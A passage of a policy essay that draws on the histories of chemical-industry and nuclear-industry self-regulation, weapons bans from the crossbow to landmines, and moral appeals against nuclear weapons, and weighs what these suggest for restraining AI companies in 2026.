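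Andrew King and Michael Lenox tested the result in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000). They followed about 3,600 facilities belonging to some 1,500 firms from 1987 to 1996, using a federal register in which American factories must report their releases of toxic chemicals. They weighted each chemical by toxicity, estimated what a facility of a given size and line of business would normally release, and measured how far each facility's releases were above or below that level. This let them compare the progress of members and non-members without treating every large plant as a dirty one.

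Members tended to pollute more than comparable firms when they joined. After the programme began, they improved no faster than non-members, and some evidence suggested they improved more slowly. King and Lenox concluded that, without penalties, poor performers could join and benefit from the programme's reputation without improving.

The study would underestimate the programme's benefits if the programme also spread better methods to non-members. But in 2013 Shanti Gamper-Rabindran and Stephen Finger reached a similar conclusion, estimating that plants in Responsible Care released about 16 percent more toxicity-weighted air pollution than they would have outside it.

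In a companion study, however, the same economists found that the programme cut accidents by more than two-thirds. This is probably because an explosion destroys the company's own plant and stops its sales, whereas steady pollution mostly harms the neighbours. Members may have used the programme to reduce dangers they were already paying for. If so, a similar programme for AI would do least to reduce risks to outsiders.

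### The nuclear operators' institute

Self-regulation has a better reputation in the nuclear industry. On 28 March 1979, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. By the end of that year, American nuclear operators had founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), and all of them joined. The political scientist Joseph Rees's study of INPO, *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), takes its title from the operators' belief that another accident at any plant could put them all out of business.

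Every year or two, INPO sends a team that includes staff from other operators to inspect each plant. The team grades the plant, and INPO does not publish its report. But at an annual meeting INPO showed the chief executives one another's grades, so the head of a badly run plant faced colleagues who knew he was putting their businesses at risk. Automatic emergency shutdowns fell from about seven per reactor in 1980 to fewer than two by the early 1990s. INPO's effect on that decline is hard to isolate, because every operator was a member and the government's Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) tightened its own rules during the same years.

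Rees's account of the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania shows how much INPO needed the NRC. INPO's inspectors criticised the plant for years, but its managers did little. In March 1987 the NRC ordered the plant to shut down after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO's president then told the company's board that its recovery plan was inadequate, and the company's top two executives left in 1988. Rees reports that people in the industry thought of the NRC as a gorilla in the closet. INPO could persuade operators to improve because the NRC could close their plants if they didn't.

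Insurance made it harder for operators to leave INPO. The NRC requires them to carry property insurance, and their mutual insurer requires INPO membership and considers INPO's grades when it sets premiums. Federal law also makes the owners of all reactors contribute to compensation after a large accident at any one of them. The system still missed some dangers. In 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found that acid had eaten nearly all the way through the reactor's steel lid, and neither INPO nor the NRC had noticed the damage building up.

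### Do AI companies meet the same conditions?

INPO's standards were hard to ignore because an accident at one member could hurt them all, INPO carried out real inspections and could exclude members, and a regulator could step in. The chemical programme lacked real inspections and a way to exclude members, and its members faced less shared risk and a weaker threat of regulation.

| Condition | Responsible Care in the 1990s | INPO | AI companies in late 2026 |
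|---|---|---|---|
| Shared fate | Partial: a common reputation | Strong: common liability and fear of closure | Weak so far |
| Inspection | Self-assessment | Regular, with grades on one scale | Begun at Anthropic and OpenAI, on terms each negotiates |
| Power to exclude | Unused | Strong, through insurance | None |
| Regulator in the background | Present, but not tied to the codes | Could close any plant | Weak federally; stronger in some states and the EU |

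The break-in at Hugging Face did not stop Anthropic or Google from selling their models, and OpenAI soon released a new one. Amodei wrote that every frontier developer should act as if the incident had happened to it, which suggests that developers did not already see it that way. In *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (Huamani and Chan, 2026), Nick Reese, a former US homeland security official, said, "We don't tolerate commercial airline crashes, but we do tolerate significant AI failures." A much worse accident could convince AI companies that they share a fate, as Three Mile Island convinced nuclear operators, but some signatories of the 2026 appeals fear an accident that nobody could learn from.

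AI companies have made the most progress on inspection. METR's role inside Anthropic resembles an INPO inspection of a nuclear plant, and METR can publish its findings, which INPO doesn't do. But INPO judges every plant by the same standards, and no operator can choose a gentler inspector.

A company that ignores the White House accord doesn't lose its licence, insurance or customers. Nvidia could hurt a reckless developer by refusing to sell it chips. But if Nvidia did so under an agreement with that developer's rivals, the refusal might count as an illegal boycott. Antitrust law therefore affects agreements to punish a company as well as agreements to slow down.

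No federal regulator can stop a frontier developer's training run the way the Nuclear Regulatory Commission shut down the Peach Bottom nuclear plant. The government's framework for reviewing frontier models is voluntary, and in September advocacy groups were still asking the White House to publish it (ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026)). States are more active. In November California sued OpenAI, alleging that the Hugging Face break-in was one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control", according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. Amodei wants any federal law to leave states free to go further and companies liable for the harm they cause. He also wrote that "no one should trust self-regulation by large tech companies as a complete solution" (quoted in thezvi's *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*).

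INPO's members were also mostly local monopolies, so an operator that helped another run a safer plant didn't lose customers to it. No regulator could give AI companies that advantage. Safety also increased revenue, because a reactor that rarely has to shut down sells more electricity, and INPO never asked its members to generate less. Better monitoring of AI agents may also pay for itself, but a developer that waits 60 days before using a new model to help build the next one earns nothing from the delay while its rivals keep working.

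## Why were some weapons banned on moral grounds while other bans failed?

Nuclear operators policed one another well partly because a regulator could close their plants. No regulator has similar power over a state that breaks a promise about weapons. Yet for nine centuries popes, doctors, scientists and campaigners have asked rulers to give up particular weapons because using them was wrong, and several of the resulting bans have held. Each of those bans may also have held because armies did not much want the weapon.

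### The crossbow

In 1139 the Second Lateran Council, a general council of the Western Church under Pope Innocent II, prohibited "that murderous art of crossbowmen and archers, which is hateful to God". The rule, canon 29, protected only Christians. It was more than a moral appeal because the penalty was anathema, a solemn exclusion from the Church.

The ban on crossbows failed anyway. *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control* (Scharre and Lamberth, 2022) surveys weapons bans since antiquity and finds that crossbows were in widespread use by the end of the twelfth century. Richard I of England, a crusader, employed crossbowmen and died of a crossbow wound in 1199. His brother John hired foreign crossbowmen, whom Magna Carta obliged him to send home in 1215.

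The council gave no reason for the ban. Scharre and Lamberth think the crossbow offended the ruling class because it let a peasant with little training kill an armoured knight. That explains the ban on crossbows but not the ban on archery in the same sentence, since archery took years to learn. Philip Hughes, a Catholic historian whose account the Kolbe Foundation reproduces, thought the council meant the catapult. Whichever weapons the council meant, rulers kept using them.

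Japan later gave up guns, a more powerful weapon, without any moral appeal. From 1607 its military government moved all gunsmiths to one city and bought nearly everything they made, and guns almost disappeared from Japanese warfare for 250 years. Japan had no dangerous neighbours and few internal enemies, whereas England had France nearby. Henry VIII restricted guns to the rich in 1523, but allowed every man over 15 to have them when he went to war with France twenty years later.

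### Three declarations at The Hague

In 1898 Tsar Nicholas II of Russia invited governments to a peace conference, speaking of the crushing burden of armaments. Peace societies across Europe campaigned in support. His ministers also had a more practical worry, that Russia could not afford to match Austria's new artillery. The conference met at The Hague in 1899 and adopted three declarations about new weapons. States that joined them promised

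- not to use projectiles whose "sole object" was to spread asphyxiating or harmful gases,
- not to use bullets that expand or flatten easily in the human body, and
- not to drop projectiles or explosives from balloons for five years.

After the balloon declaration lapsed, governments renewed it in 1907, but Germany, France and Russia did not sign. A separate rule that year forbade attacks on undefended towns "by whatever means". In August 1914 a German airship bombed Liège in Belgium and killed nine civilians, and soon all sides were bombing cities.

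Nobody had a gas shell in 1899, when delegates agreed to ban them. Price and Tannenwald report in *Norms and Deterrence* that the delegates accepted the ban largely because they thought it unimportant. In October 1914 Germany fired 3,000 shells containing a chemical irritant at British troops. The ban covered only shells whose sole object was to spread gas, and these also contained shrapnel. In January 1915 Germany fired 18,000 tear-gas shells at the Russians. Neither attack achieved anything. Then, on 22 April 1915, German soldiers near Ypres opened 5,730 canisters by hand and let the wind carry 170 tons of chlorine into the French and British lines. When Britain and France protested, Germany answered that the 1899 declaration covered only projectiles. Britain released chlorine too within months. By 1918 the armies had fired 66 million gas shells, and gas had killed about 90,000 people,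 less than 1 percent of the war's dead.

Only the ban on expanding bullets held. Britain had made such bullets at Dum Dum, near Calcutta, and its delegates argued that ordinary ones did not reliably stop "savages". Britain joined the declaration in 1907, and armies have mostly complied since, even though expanding bullets are useful. Police forces and hunters prefer them because they stop a target faster and are less likely to pass through and hit a bystander. But an army loses little by complying, because an ordinary rifle bullet usually puts a soldier out of the fight as well.

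### Why armies held back from gas in the Second World War

In February 1918 the International Committee of the Red Cross publicly appealed to the warring states to stop using poison gas, but they kept using it until the armistice. At a naval conference in Washington after the war, an expert subcommittee unanimously recommended limiting gas in the same way as high explosives, by forbidding its use against cities. The US Secretary of State, Charles Evans Hughes, instead pushed through a treaty that completely banned first use. France never ratified the treaty, but its wording passed into the Geneva Protocol of 1925, which prohibits the use of chemical and bacteriological weapons in war.

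The fear of gas behind these treaties came partly from people who promoted gas weapons. Price and Tannenwald describe how the chemical industry and the armies' gas services exaggerated the danger to win tariffs and budgets, and in doing so frightened the public into wanting a ban.

The protocol didn't stop states from making gas, and many reserved the right to use it if an enemy used it first. Italy used gas in Ethiopia in 1935–36, and Japan used it in China. But when the major powers fought one another in the Second World War, they used almost no gas on the battlefield, though each had tens of thousands of tons of mustard gas. Germany did use gas to murder people in the Holocaust.

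Deterrence is the obvious explanation, since Ethiopia and China could not retaliate with gas, while Britain, Germany and the United States could. Scharre and Lamberth add that by 1939 generals knew gas would not win a war, so using it first would bring new suffering and no advantage. British records support them. In July 1944 Winston Churchill asked his military chiefs to consider gas attacks on Germany. He called it absurd to consider morality when everybody had used gas in the previous war without a complaint from moralists or the Church. The chiefs advised against the attacks because Germany would retaliate and the gain would not be decisive.

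The political scientist Richard Price thinks fear of retaliation was not the main reason governments refrained from using gas. He and Nina Tannenwald point out that the same fear didn't stop them from bombing cities, which killed far more people. They argue that governments had come to treat gas as different from other weapons, with a *taboo* against its use that uncivilised nations might break but civilised ones did not. Officers who saw gas this way neglected to train and equip their troops for it, which gave them another reason not to start. Price and Tannenwald also note that American troops in the Pacific did not use gas, despite suffering heavy losses against Japanese soldiers in caves and tunnels, where it would have been very effective. They argue that Japan could not have retaliated.

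The Pacific is weaker evidence than it looks. Until May 1945, a gas attack on Japan might have led Germany to use gas in Europe, and afterwards American planners considered using gas in the invasion of Japan, which never took place. But deterrence does not easily answer the question about bombing. The two explanations probably apply to different periods. Between the wars, moral revulsion helped keep gas out of ordinary military planning, and once the war began, fear of retaliation stopped men like Churchill, who felt no revulsion, from using it.

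In later cases, the taboo affected what governments said more reliably than what they did. In the 1920s a US senator, David Reed, could still argue that gas was kinder than bayonets and shrapnel. Iraq, which used gas against Iran in the 1980s, made no such claim and didn't admit to using it until the last year of the war. In Price's view, as reported in BackStory's *Rules of Engagement*, governments that hid their use of gas helped to mark it as aberrant. After the large chemical attack in Syria in 2013, both sides denied responsibility and Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention. Price (2013) argued in *Taboo or not taboo* that the attack had reinforced the taboo. He was too hopeful about Syria, where President Bashar al-Assad's forces later used chemical weapons again, against people who had none to retaliate with.

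### A promise the Soviet Union did not believe

On 25 November 1969 President Richard Nixon renounced biological weapons and ordered the destruction of American stocks, without waiting for other countries to do the same. He said that mankind already carried too many of the seeds of its own destruction. About 5,000 scientists had petitioned his predecessor to review chemical and biological weapons policy, and the Harvard biologist Matthew Meselson had pressed the case inside government. The public was uneasy after a nerve agent test in Utah apparently killed some 6,000 sheep in 1968.

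Nixon's advisers had other reasons for giving up germ weapons. Germs act slowly and can drift back over the side that releases them. The United States also had nuclear weapons for deterrence already, and Nixon's speechwriter William Safire recalled him saying in private that if anyone used germs on the country, "we'll nuke 'em". Germ weapons were cheap too, so if they became accepted, poorer countries could more easily threaten the United States.

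The 1972 Biological Weapons Convention went further than the Geneva Protocol by banning states from developing, producing or stockpiling these weapons, but it did not provide for inspections. A state that suspected another of cheating could complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

The Soviet Union signed the convention while building a new generation of biological weapons, in a huge secret programme that continued into the 1990s. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people, and the government blamed bad meat. Ken Alibek, a senior manager of the programme who left for the United States in 1992, wrote that he and his colleagues had never believed Nixon's announcement and assumed the Americans were hiding their own programme better. Nixon gave up a weapon he hardly needed, so the Soviet deception did not cause the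 United States to lose a war, but his example didn't persuade the Soviet Union, the rival it was most meant to impress.

### Lasers and landmines

By the early 1990s several armies were developing lasers that could permanently blind soldiers. Sweden and the Red Cross had been asking for a ban for years, and in 1995 Human Rights Watch publicised American laser programmes. The United States dropped its opposition that September, and in October governments adopted a protocol prohibiting laser weapons "specifically designed" to cause permanent blindness. No army is known to have fielded them widely since. Scharre and Lamberth find it hard to say why blinding a soldier is worse than killing him. They also point out that the ban barely constrains armies, which may still use lasers that dazzle an enemy temporarily.

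Landmines were different because nearly every army had them. Six humanitarian and human rights organisations founded the International Campaign to Ban Landmines in 1992. Religious groups took a visible part. The Jesuit Refugee Service worked with mine survivors in Cambodia, the Buddhist monk Maha Ghosananda led peace walks through mined areas there, and John Paul II called for an end to landmines. Their influence is hard to separate from that of the doctors and war veterans who campaigned with them.

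UN talks had produced only modest limits because every state had to agree. In October 1996 Canada's foreign minister, Lloyd Axworthy, invited governments to return to Ottawa in fourteen months to sign a complete ban on antipersonnel mines, leaving out any state that objected. According to Global Rift's *The Ottawa Treaty at 29* (2026), 122 countries signed in December 1997, two months after the campaign for the ban and its coordinator, Jody Williams, won the Nobel Peace Prize. The Holy See also signed. Tun Channareth, a Cambodian who had lost both legs to a mine and worked with the Jesuits, accepted the campaign's share of the prize.

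Many soldiers thought they could fight without landmines. In 1996, fifteen retired American commanders, including Norman Schwarzkopf, who led the coalition in the Gulf War, told President Clinton that a ban would be militarily responsible. The United States still did not join the ban, and neither did Russia or China, but the countries that joined did much of what they promised. Global Rift cites figures from *Landmine Monitor*, the campaign's annual report, showing that 94 countries have finished destroying their stockpiles, more than 55 million mines in all.

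Russia's invasion of Ukraine then convinced five of its neighbours that they could no longer do without landmines. Human Rights Watch's *Landmines action needed to reinforce ban* (2025) records that Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania gave notice in June 2025 that they would leave the Mine Ban Treaty, followed by Finland in July and Poland in August. Each left six months after giving notice. The National's *Landmine casualties hit five-year high as refugees return to Syria* (2026) reports that Poland intends to acquire almost 15 million mines and that Finland will start producing a million in 2028. Finland had destroyed about a million after joining the treaty in 2012.

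These withdrawals were legal. A state can leave on six months' notice unless it is at war when the notice runs out, which gives a government that fears war a reason to leave before one starts. Ukraine, already at war, tried to "suspend" the treaty instead, which the treaty does not allow. *Landmine Monitor* found Ukraine using and producing mines, some of them 3D-printed.

The treaty still has 162 members, including Lebanon, which joined during a conflict. Mines and other explosive remnants killed or injured at least 6,929 people in 2025, the most in five years. Based on country figures in the Los Angeles Times' *Global land mine casualties hit a 5-year high* (2026), about half of them were in Myanmar and Syria, neither of which had ever joined the treaty.

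| Rule | Who appealed | What happened | Explanation from military interest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crossbows and archery against Christians, 1139 | Pope and bishops | Rulers ignored it | Too useful |
| Gas projectiles, 1899 | Tsar, peace societies | Broken by 1915 | Armies hoped gas would end a stalemate |
| Expanding bullets, 1899 | Tsar, peace societies | Mostly kept | Ordinary bullets do the job |
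| Projectiles from balloons, 1899 and 1907 | Tsar, peace societies | Lapsed, then renewed without several major powers; cities bombed from 1914 | Aircraft kept improving |
| Use of gas and germs, 1925 | Red Cross, a frightened public | Mostly kept between major powers; gas used on weaker enemies | Fear of retaliation, little to gain |
| Possession of biological weapons, 1972 | Scientists | Large secret Soviet breach | Unreliable, and nuclear weapons deterred better |
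| Blinding lasers, 1995 | Sweden, Red Cross, Human Rights Watch | Kept so far | Dazzling lasers remain legal |
| Landmines, 1997 | Humanitarian and religious groups | Over 55 million destroyed; five states left | Europe felt safe in the 1990s |

### Which conditions made the difference

Scharre and Lamberth, building on comparisons by the legal scholars Sean Watts and Rebecca Crootof, agree with them that a weapon's military value has the most influence on whether a ban succeeds. States rarely give up something that wins battles. The table mostly fits this view, but it's easy to decide afterwards that a weapon armies gave up can't have been worth much. Price and Tannenwald object that military staffs often assessed gas favourably. Value also changes with circumstances: the mines Finland wants now are not much deadlier than those it destroyed, but Russia looks far more dangerous.

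Visible victims help a campaign start. Photographs of children without legs did more for the landmine ban than any legal argument. But the laser ban came before there were victims to photograph, and film of burning cities did not stop the bombing. Crootof thinks public opinion matters but is "far from decisive".

A clear line between what is allowed and what is forbidden is a better-supported explanation, because the Second World War allows a fairly close comparison. On 1 September 1939 President Franklin Roosevelt appealed to the warring governments not to bomb civilians or undefended cities. Britain, France and Germany agreed, provided that their enemies did the same. Germany bombed Warsaw anyway, arguing that the city had defences, and Poland had little ability to retaliate. Britain and Germany showed some restraint towards each other for almost a year. Both claimed to aim only at military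 targets, but these were in or near cities, and the bombs often missed. On 24 August 1940 German bombers lost their way at night and hit central London by mistake. Britain bombed Berlin in reply, and the restraint collapsed.

Nobody could make the same mistake with gas, because any gas attack broke the rule, whatever its target. If the experts at Washington had got their way, the rule for gas would have resembled the rule for bombs and might well have collapsed in the same way. Scharre and Lamberth argue that a "no AI" rule would be less clear than "no gas" because people disagree about what counts as AI and armies use much of it for routine work such as maintenance. They expect bans on narrow uses to have a better chance.

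A ban on possessing weapons needs inspections far more than a ban on using them. The Geneva Protocol and the ban on expanding bullets have no inspectors, and armies have mostly kept to both. Soldiers usually know when an enemy has gassed them, and a wound can show what sort of bullet made it, but a secret factory leaves no such evidence. The Chemical Weapons Convention, which has inspectors, has a better record on stockpiles than the 1972 Biological Weapons Convention, which has none.

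Campaigners often say that a ban should come before armies depend on the weapon. This worked for blinding lasers but failed for gas and balloons, which states tried to ban when they were equally new. At that stage an army has less to give up, but it also doesn't know how useful the weapon will be, and in 1915 Germany thought gas might break the deadlock. Early rules are also hard to word. The 1899 declaration covered projectiles whose sole object was to spread gas, and Germany used both "projectiles" and "sole object" to argue that its attacks were allowed. The laser protocol closed the second gap by covering weapons with blinding as their sole combat function "or as one of their combat functions". Scharre and Lamberth recommend that early bans focus on a weapon's purpose, as this one does, because its technical details will change. They regard the decades after 1868, when governments tried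 to control the weapons of the industrial revolution, as the closest parallel to military AI.

That list omits a condition that may matter as much as any on it. The histories of gas, bombing and landmines suggest that restraint lasts longest when each side expects the other to reply in kind, or when neither expects to fight. Finland could keep its promise about mines while it felt safe. Zaghloul (2026), in *Finland’s Landmine U-Turn Raises Questions About Its Global AI Control Push*, discusses the country's €100 million mine purchase alongside its efforts to get other states to accept limits on AI. Other governments may reasonably wonder how long a country that felt threatened would keep to such limits.

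### What the famous cases leave out

Writers who think moral bans are futile tend to cite the crossbow, while those who think such bans work cite landmines. Either example can mislead, and so can the longer list in the table.

Whether a weapons ban seems to have worked depends on when it is judged. The gas ban looked sound in 1913, worthless in 1918 and impressive in 1945. By 2015 even Russia and China had largely stopped defending landmines in public, and an author who chose the landmine treaty as a model that year could not have known that five European members would leave it.

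The successful bans also built on one another. Price and Tannenwald argue that the Washington and Geneva bans on gas were possible only because delegates thought they were repeating the Hague declaration, and the conventions of 1972 and 1993 built on Geneva. The four successes therefore partly reflect a single taboo. Hindu law texts condemned poisoned arrows some two thousand years ago, so a new weapon without such a history may be harder to ban.

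Scholars drew their conditions for a successful ban from the same few dozen cases that the conditions are meant to explain. Crootof lists eight factors and Watts six, and with that many factors, almost any outcome will have a plausible explanation. A fairer test would be to predict which of today's proposed bans will last and check the predictions in twenty years.

A list of bans leaves out restraint without a treaty and appeals that failed. The United States and the Soviet Union each cancelled programmes for shooting down satellites in the 1980s without any formal agreement. In February 1932 women's organisations brought petitions with about eight million signatures to the World Disarmament Conference in Geneva, many times the number behind any appeal about AI in 2026. The conference broke up two years later without an agreement.

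## What did moral appeals achieve in the nuclear arms race?

The nuclear bomb has drawn more moral appeals than any other weapon. Ten states have built it and only South Africa has given it up, but no state has used it in war since August 1945. Historians and political scientists still disagree about how much the appeals contributed to that restraint.

### The scientists who built the first bombs

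In June 1945, a month before the first nuclear test, seven scientists at the Manhattan Project's laboratory in Chicago asked the US government not to use the bomb on Japan without warning. Their chairman was James Franck, a physicist who had left Nazi Germany. *The Franck Report* (Franck, Hughes and colleagues, 1945) proposed first showing the weapon to representatives of other countries in a desert or on a barren island.

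The Franck committee argued more from American interests than from the wrongness of killing civilians. It warned that if the United States used the bomb without warning, other countries would be unlikely to trust it to help abolish such weapons. Without an agreement, the committee predicted, an arms race would start no later than the morning after the first demonstration, and secrecy could not prevent it because foreign physicists already knew the basic science. The committee expected other countries to need three or four years to overcome the American head start. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949, four years after Hiroshima. The committee also warned that no "paper agreement can be sufficient" without real controls, and suggested posting international agents at uranium mines.

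According to Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*, a panel of senior scientists that included Robert Oppenheimer and Enrico Fermi disagreed, concluding that no technical demonstration would convince Japan to surrender.

Leo Szilard, a member of Franck's committee who had helped to start the American bomb project, then tried a more openly moral appeal. In *Szilard Petition, cover letter, July 4, 1945*, he told colleagues that an early version of his petition was "based on purely moral considerations". The final version, *A Petition to the President of the United States* (Szilard, 1945), was milder and was signed by 69 others. In it, Szilard wrote that America's lead brought an "obligation of restraint", but accepted that the country might be forced to use the bomb if Japan knew the terms of surrender and refused them. President Harry Truman almost certainly never saw the petition, because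 officials held it back until it was too late. Officials later sorted the signers into "Important" and "Not Important" and noted when many of them had left the project. Gene Dannen, who published the petition online, takes these lists as a sign of retaliation.

Both documents were secret, so voters, bishops and newspapers could not take up the argument, and officials could ignore it without explaining themselves. After the war the scientists went public. In 1946 they helped persuade Congress to put nuclear research under a civilian commission instead of the army. They had less success with international control. The United States presented a plan to the United Nations that year, but the Soviet Union wanted existing bombs destroyed first, and the talks failed.

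### Whether to build the hydrogen bomb

An atomic bomb releases energy by splitting heavy atoms. A hydrogen bomb, which scientists in 1949 called the "Super", uses an atomic bomb to make light atoms fuse, and adding more fuel makes the explosion larger with no natural limit. On 5 October 1949, soon after the Soviet test, Lewis Strauss of the Atomic Energy Commission urged an all-out effort to build a hydrogen bomb. The commission asked its scientific advisers, chaired by Oppenheimer, for advice.

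When the General Advisory Committee met on 29 and 30 October 1949, none of the eight members present would endorse developing the Super, or hydrogen bomb. They were not pacifists, since their report also recommended producing more nuclear material and making atomic weapons available for the battlefield. They thought a determined effort to build the Super had a better than even chance of success within five years (General Advisory Committee, 1949).

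Six of the eight, including Oppenheimer and the president of Harvard, James Conant, wanted the United States to renounce the weapon unconditionally. They gave several reasons:

- A bomb without an upper limit might become "a weapon of genocide", and this danger outweighed any military advantage.
- Owning it would turn world opinion against the United States.
- An American hydrogen bomb would not deter the Soviet Union from building one. If the Soviets ever used theirs, America's large stock of atomic bombs would be enough to retaliate.
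- By holding back, the United States could set an example that limited "the totality of war".

Fermi and Isidor Rabi, both Nobel laureates in physics, wrote a separate statement in stronger moral terms. They called the Super "necessarily an evil thing considered in any light" and wanted Truman to tell the world that starting to develop it was "wrong on fundamental ethical principles". Milestone Documents' *General Advisory Committee Report on the Building of the H-Bomb* describes their view as a refusal regardless of what the Soviets did. That is hard to reconcile with the committee's report, in which some members wanted to make renunciation depend on the Soviet response. Fermi and Rabi proposed inviting other countries to join a pledge, and they addressed cheating more carefully than their colleagues did. They expected instruments to detect a test by any country that broke the pledge, and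 they too counted on atomic bombs for retaliation.

Oppenheimer also had practical reasons for opposing the hydrogen bomb. According to Time's *A Matter of Energy*, one of his main objections was that it would divert people and material from atomic bombs to an uncertain project. His opponents still treated his position as disloyal. In 1954, at the hearing after which the government revoked his security clearance, a lawyer asked whether the majority had objected only to a crash programme. Oppenheimer answered, according to Time's *The Oppenheimer Case*, "It opposed the program."

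Three of the five atomic energy commissioners also opposed going ahead, but the military chiefs and leading members of Congress wanted the bomb. On 31 January 1950 Truman met his three senior advisers on the question for about seven minutes. He asked whether the Russians could build it, was told they could, and said the United States had no choice. He presented the decision as part of his responsibility as commander in chief in a statement reproduced in the Nuclear Museum's *Hydrogen Bomb* (2014). The first American device exploded in November 1952 with about 700 times the force of the Hiroshima bomb. By then Oppenheimer had dropped his opposition, after a new design in 1951 showed that such a bomb would work.

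David Holloway, a Stanford historian who drew on Soviet memoirs and interviews for *Stalin and the Bomb* (1994), thought it very unlikely that Stalin would have held back from building a hydrogen bomb if Truman had. Soviet physicists, including the young Andrei Sakharov, had been working on one since 1948. Sakharov, who later became a dissident and won the Nobel Peace Prize, wrote that Stalin would have taken an American renunciation for a trick or for stupidity, and would have gone ahead in either case. There is some evidence that Truman's announcement sped up the existing Soviet programme. German Goncharov, a physicist in the programme, reported in 1996 that the government ordered the bomb's construction on 26 February 1950, less than four weeks after Truman spoke.

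Restraint might have been safe even if Stalin ignored it. Herbert York, a former director of the Livermore weapons laboratory, concluded in Scientific American's *The Debate over the Hydrogen Bomb* (1975) that the committee had been "basically correct". The Soviet Union did not test a full hydrogen bomb until November 1955. York argued that the United States could have waited for signs of Soviet progress and still caught up before facing an arsenal of hydrogen bombs. In the meantime it had an ordinary atomic bomb, tested in 1952, with more than 30 times the force of the one dropped on Hiroshima. But York made this judgment knowing how slowly the Soviets had progressed, which Truman did not know.

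### Fallout and the test ban

On 1 March 1954 an American hydrogen bomb test at Bikini Atoll proved more than twice as powerful as planned. It spread radioactive dust over Marshall Islanders and a Japanese fishing boat, the *Lucky Dragon*. One of the boat's 23 crew died that September. From then on, opponents of nuclear weapons could point to peacetime victims.

In July 1955 the philosopher Bertrand Russell published a manifesto that Albert Einstein had signed shortly before his death. Nine other scientists signed it. They warned that a war with hydrogen bombs might end the human race and asked governments to settle every dispute peacefully. No government renounced war. But the manifesto led to the Pugwash conferences, which from 1957 brought Soviet and Western scientists together to discuss arms control in private. The political scientist Matthew Evangelista, in *Unarmed Forces* (1999),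 credits such contacts with helping persuade Soviet leaders to accept limits on testing and missile defences.

Other campaigners asked only for an end to nuclear testing. In April 1957, radio stations in some 50 countries broadcast a warning about fallout from Albert Schweitzer, a theologian and doctor famous for his hospital in Gabon. The following January, the chemist Linus Pauling gave the United Nations a petition from more than 9,000 scientists. Parents worried about strontium-90, a radioactive substance in fallout that gets into milk and then into children's bones. Researchers in St Louis collected hundreds of thousands of baby teeth to measure it.

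Governments noticed the moral appeals. President Dwight Eisenhower told officials in 1958 that world opinion had more power than hydrogen bombs to push the United States into certain policies. That November the three nuclear powers, the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain, stopped testing without signing an agreement. The pause ended in September 1961, when the Soviet Union resumed testing. A month later it exploded the largest bomb ever tested.

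The Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 frightened both President John F. Kennedy and the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev. Norman Cousins, an American editor and campaigner against nuclear testing, carried messages between the two leaders and Pope John XXIII. In *Pacem in Terris*, published in April 1963, the pope called for a ban on nuclear weapons with an effective system of control. In August the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain signed the Partial Test Ban Treaty, which forbids nuclear explosions in the atmosphere, in space and under water.

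Jerome Wiesner, Kennedy's science adviser, said that Pauling and two protest groups, rather than officials, deserved most of the credit for moving the president toward a test ban. The Pope's part is harder to isolate, because test-ban talks had been under way since 1958 and the missile crisis had given both leaders a strong reason to succeed. Campaigners had made fallout a political problem, and the treaty solved it but did little to slow the arms race. The United States wanted at least seven inspections a year to check a ban on underground tests, the Soviet Union offered three, and the negotiators left underground tests out of the treaty. American laboratories conducted about twice as many tests after the treaty as before it. France and China did not sign, and China tested in the atmosphere until 1980.

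### The freeze

In 1980 Randall Forsberg, an American arms researcher, proposed that the United States and the Soviet Union freeze the testing, production and deployment of nuclear weapons. About a million people demonstrated in New York on 12 June 1982. That autumn voters approved a freeze in nine of the ten states that held a referendum. In May 1983 the US Catholic bishops published a letter on nuclear war, and the House of Representatives passed a freeze resolution by 278 votes to 149.

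The Senate rejected the freeze, and nuclear weapons production continued. NATO put new American missiles into Western Europe in November 1983 despite huge protests there, and President Ronald Reagan won 49 states in 1984.

But by April 1982 Reagan had begun to speak differently, saying that a nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought" and telling protesters, "I'm with you." The next month he proposed talks on cutting long-range weapons. The political scientist Jeffrey Knopf found in *Domestic Society and International Cooperation* (1998) that the protests had pushed the administration to negotiate sooner than it wanted. In 1987 Reagan and the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev signed a treaty that eliminated 2,692 medium-range missiles. Reagan's supporters credit the missiles he deployed, which gave him something to trade, and his own dislike of nuclear weapons. Gorbachev's rise to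 power mattered at least as much. The protests can explain why Reagan offered talks in 1982, but they don't explain the Soviet decision to sign a treaty five years later.

### A treaty without the nuclear powers

In July 2017, 122 states voted at the United Nations for the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, which bans making, owning, using or threatening to use them. Its supporters followed the landmine campaign's example by going ahead without the states that objected.

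The Holy See was unusually involved in the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons. At a conference in Vienna in 2014, it circulated a paper that questioned whether deterrence was still morally acceptable. It voted for the treaty in 2017, then signed and ratified it on 20 September, the first day it could. That November, Pope Francis said that even possessing nuclear weapons should be firmly condemned. This was much stricter than the Church's position in 1982, when John Paul II told the United Nations that deterrence could still be morally acceptable as a step towards disarmament.

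The treaty entered into force in January 2021. More than 70 states have joined, but none of them has nuclear weapons or belongs to NATO. The treaty may have affected what governments say. In June 2022, after Russian threats over Ukraine, its members declared that any use or threat of use of nuclear weapons violates international law. That November, leaders of the G20, a group of large economies that includes Russia, the United States and China, jointly called such use or threats "inadmissible". But India and China had also been pressing Russia on the point, so it is uncertain how much the treaty contributed to that statement. Russia did not change its forces.

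### Protest, taboo or deterrence?

The American historian Lawrence Wittner makes the strongest claim for the protesters. His three-volume *The Struggle Against the Bomb* (1993–2003) argues that governments held back from nuclear war and accepted arms control mainly because of public pressure. His best evidence comes from inside governments, such as Eisenhower's remark about world opinion, because politicians speaking in private had no reason to exaggerate the protesters' influence. But leaders who complained about the protests may still have made their decisions for other reasons.

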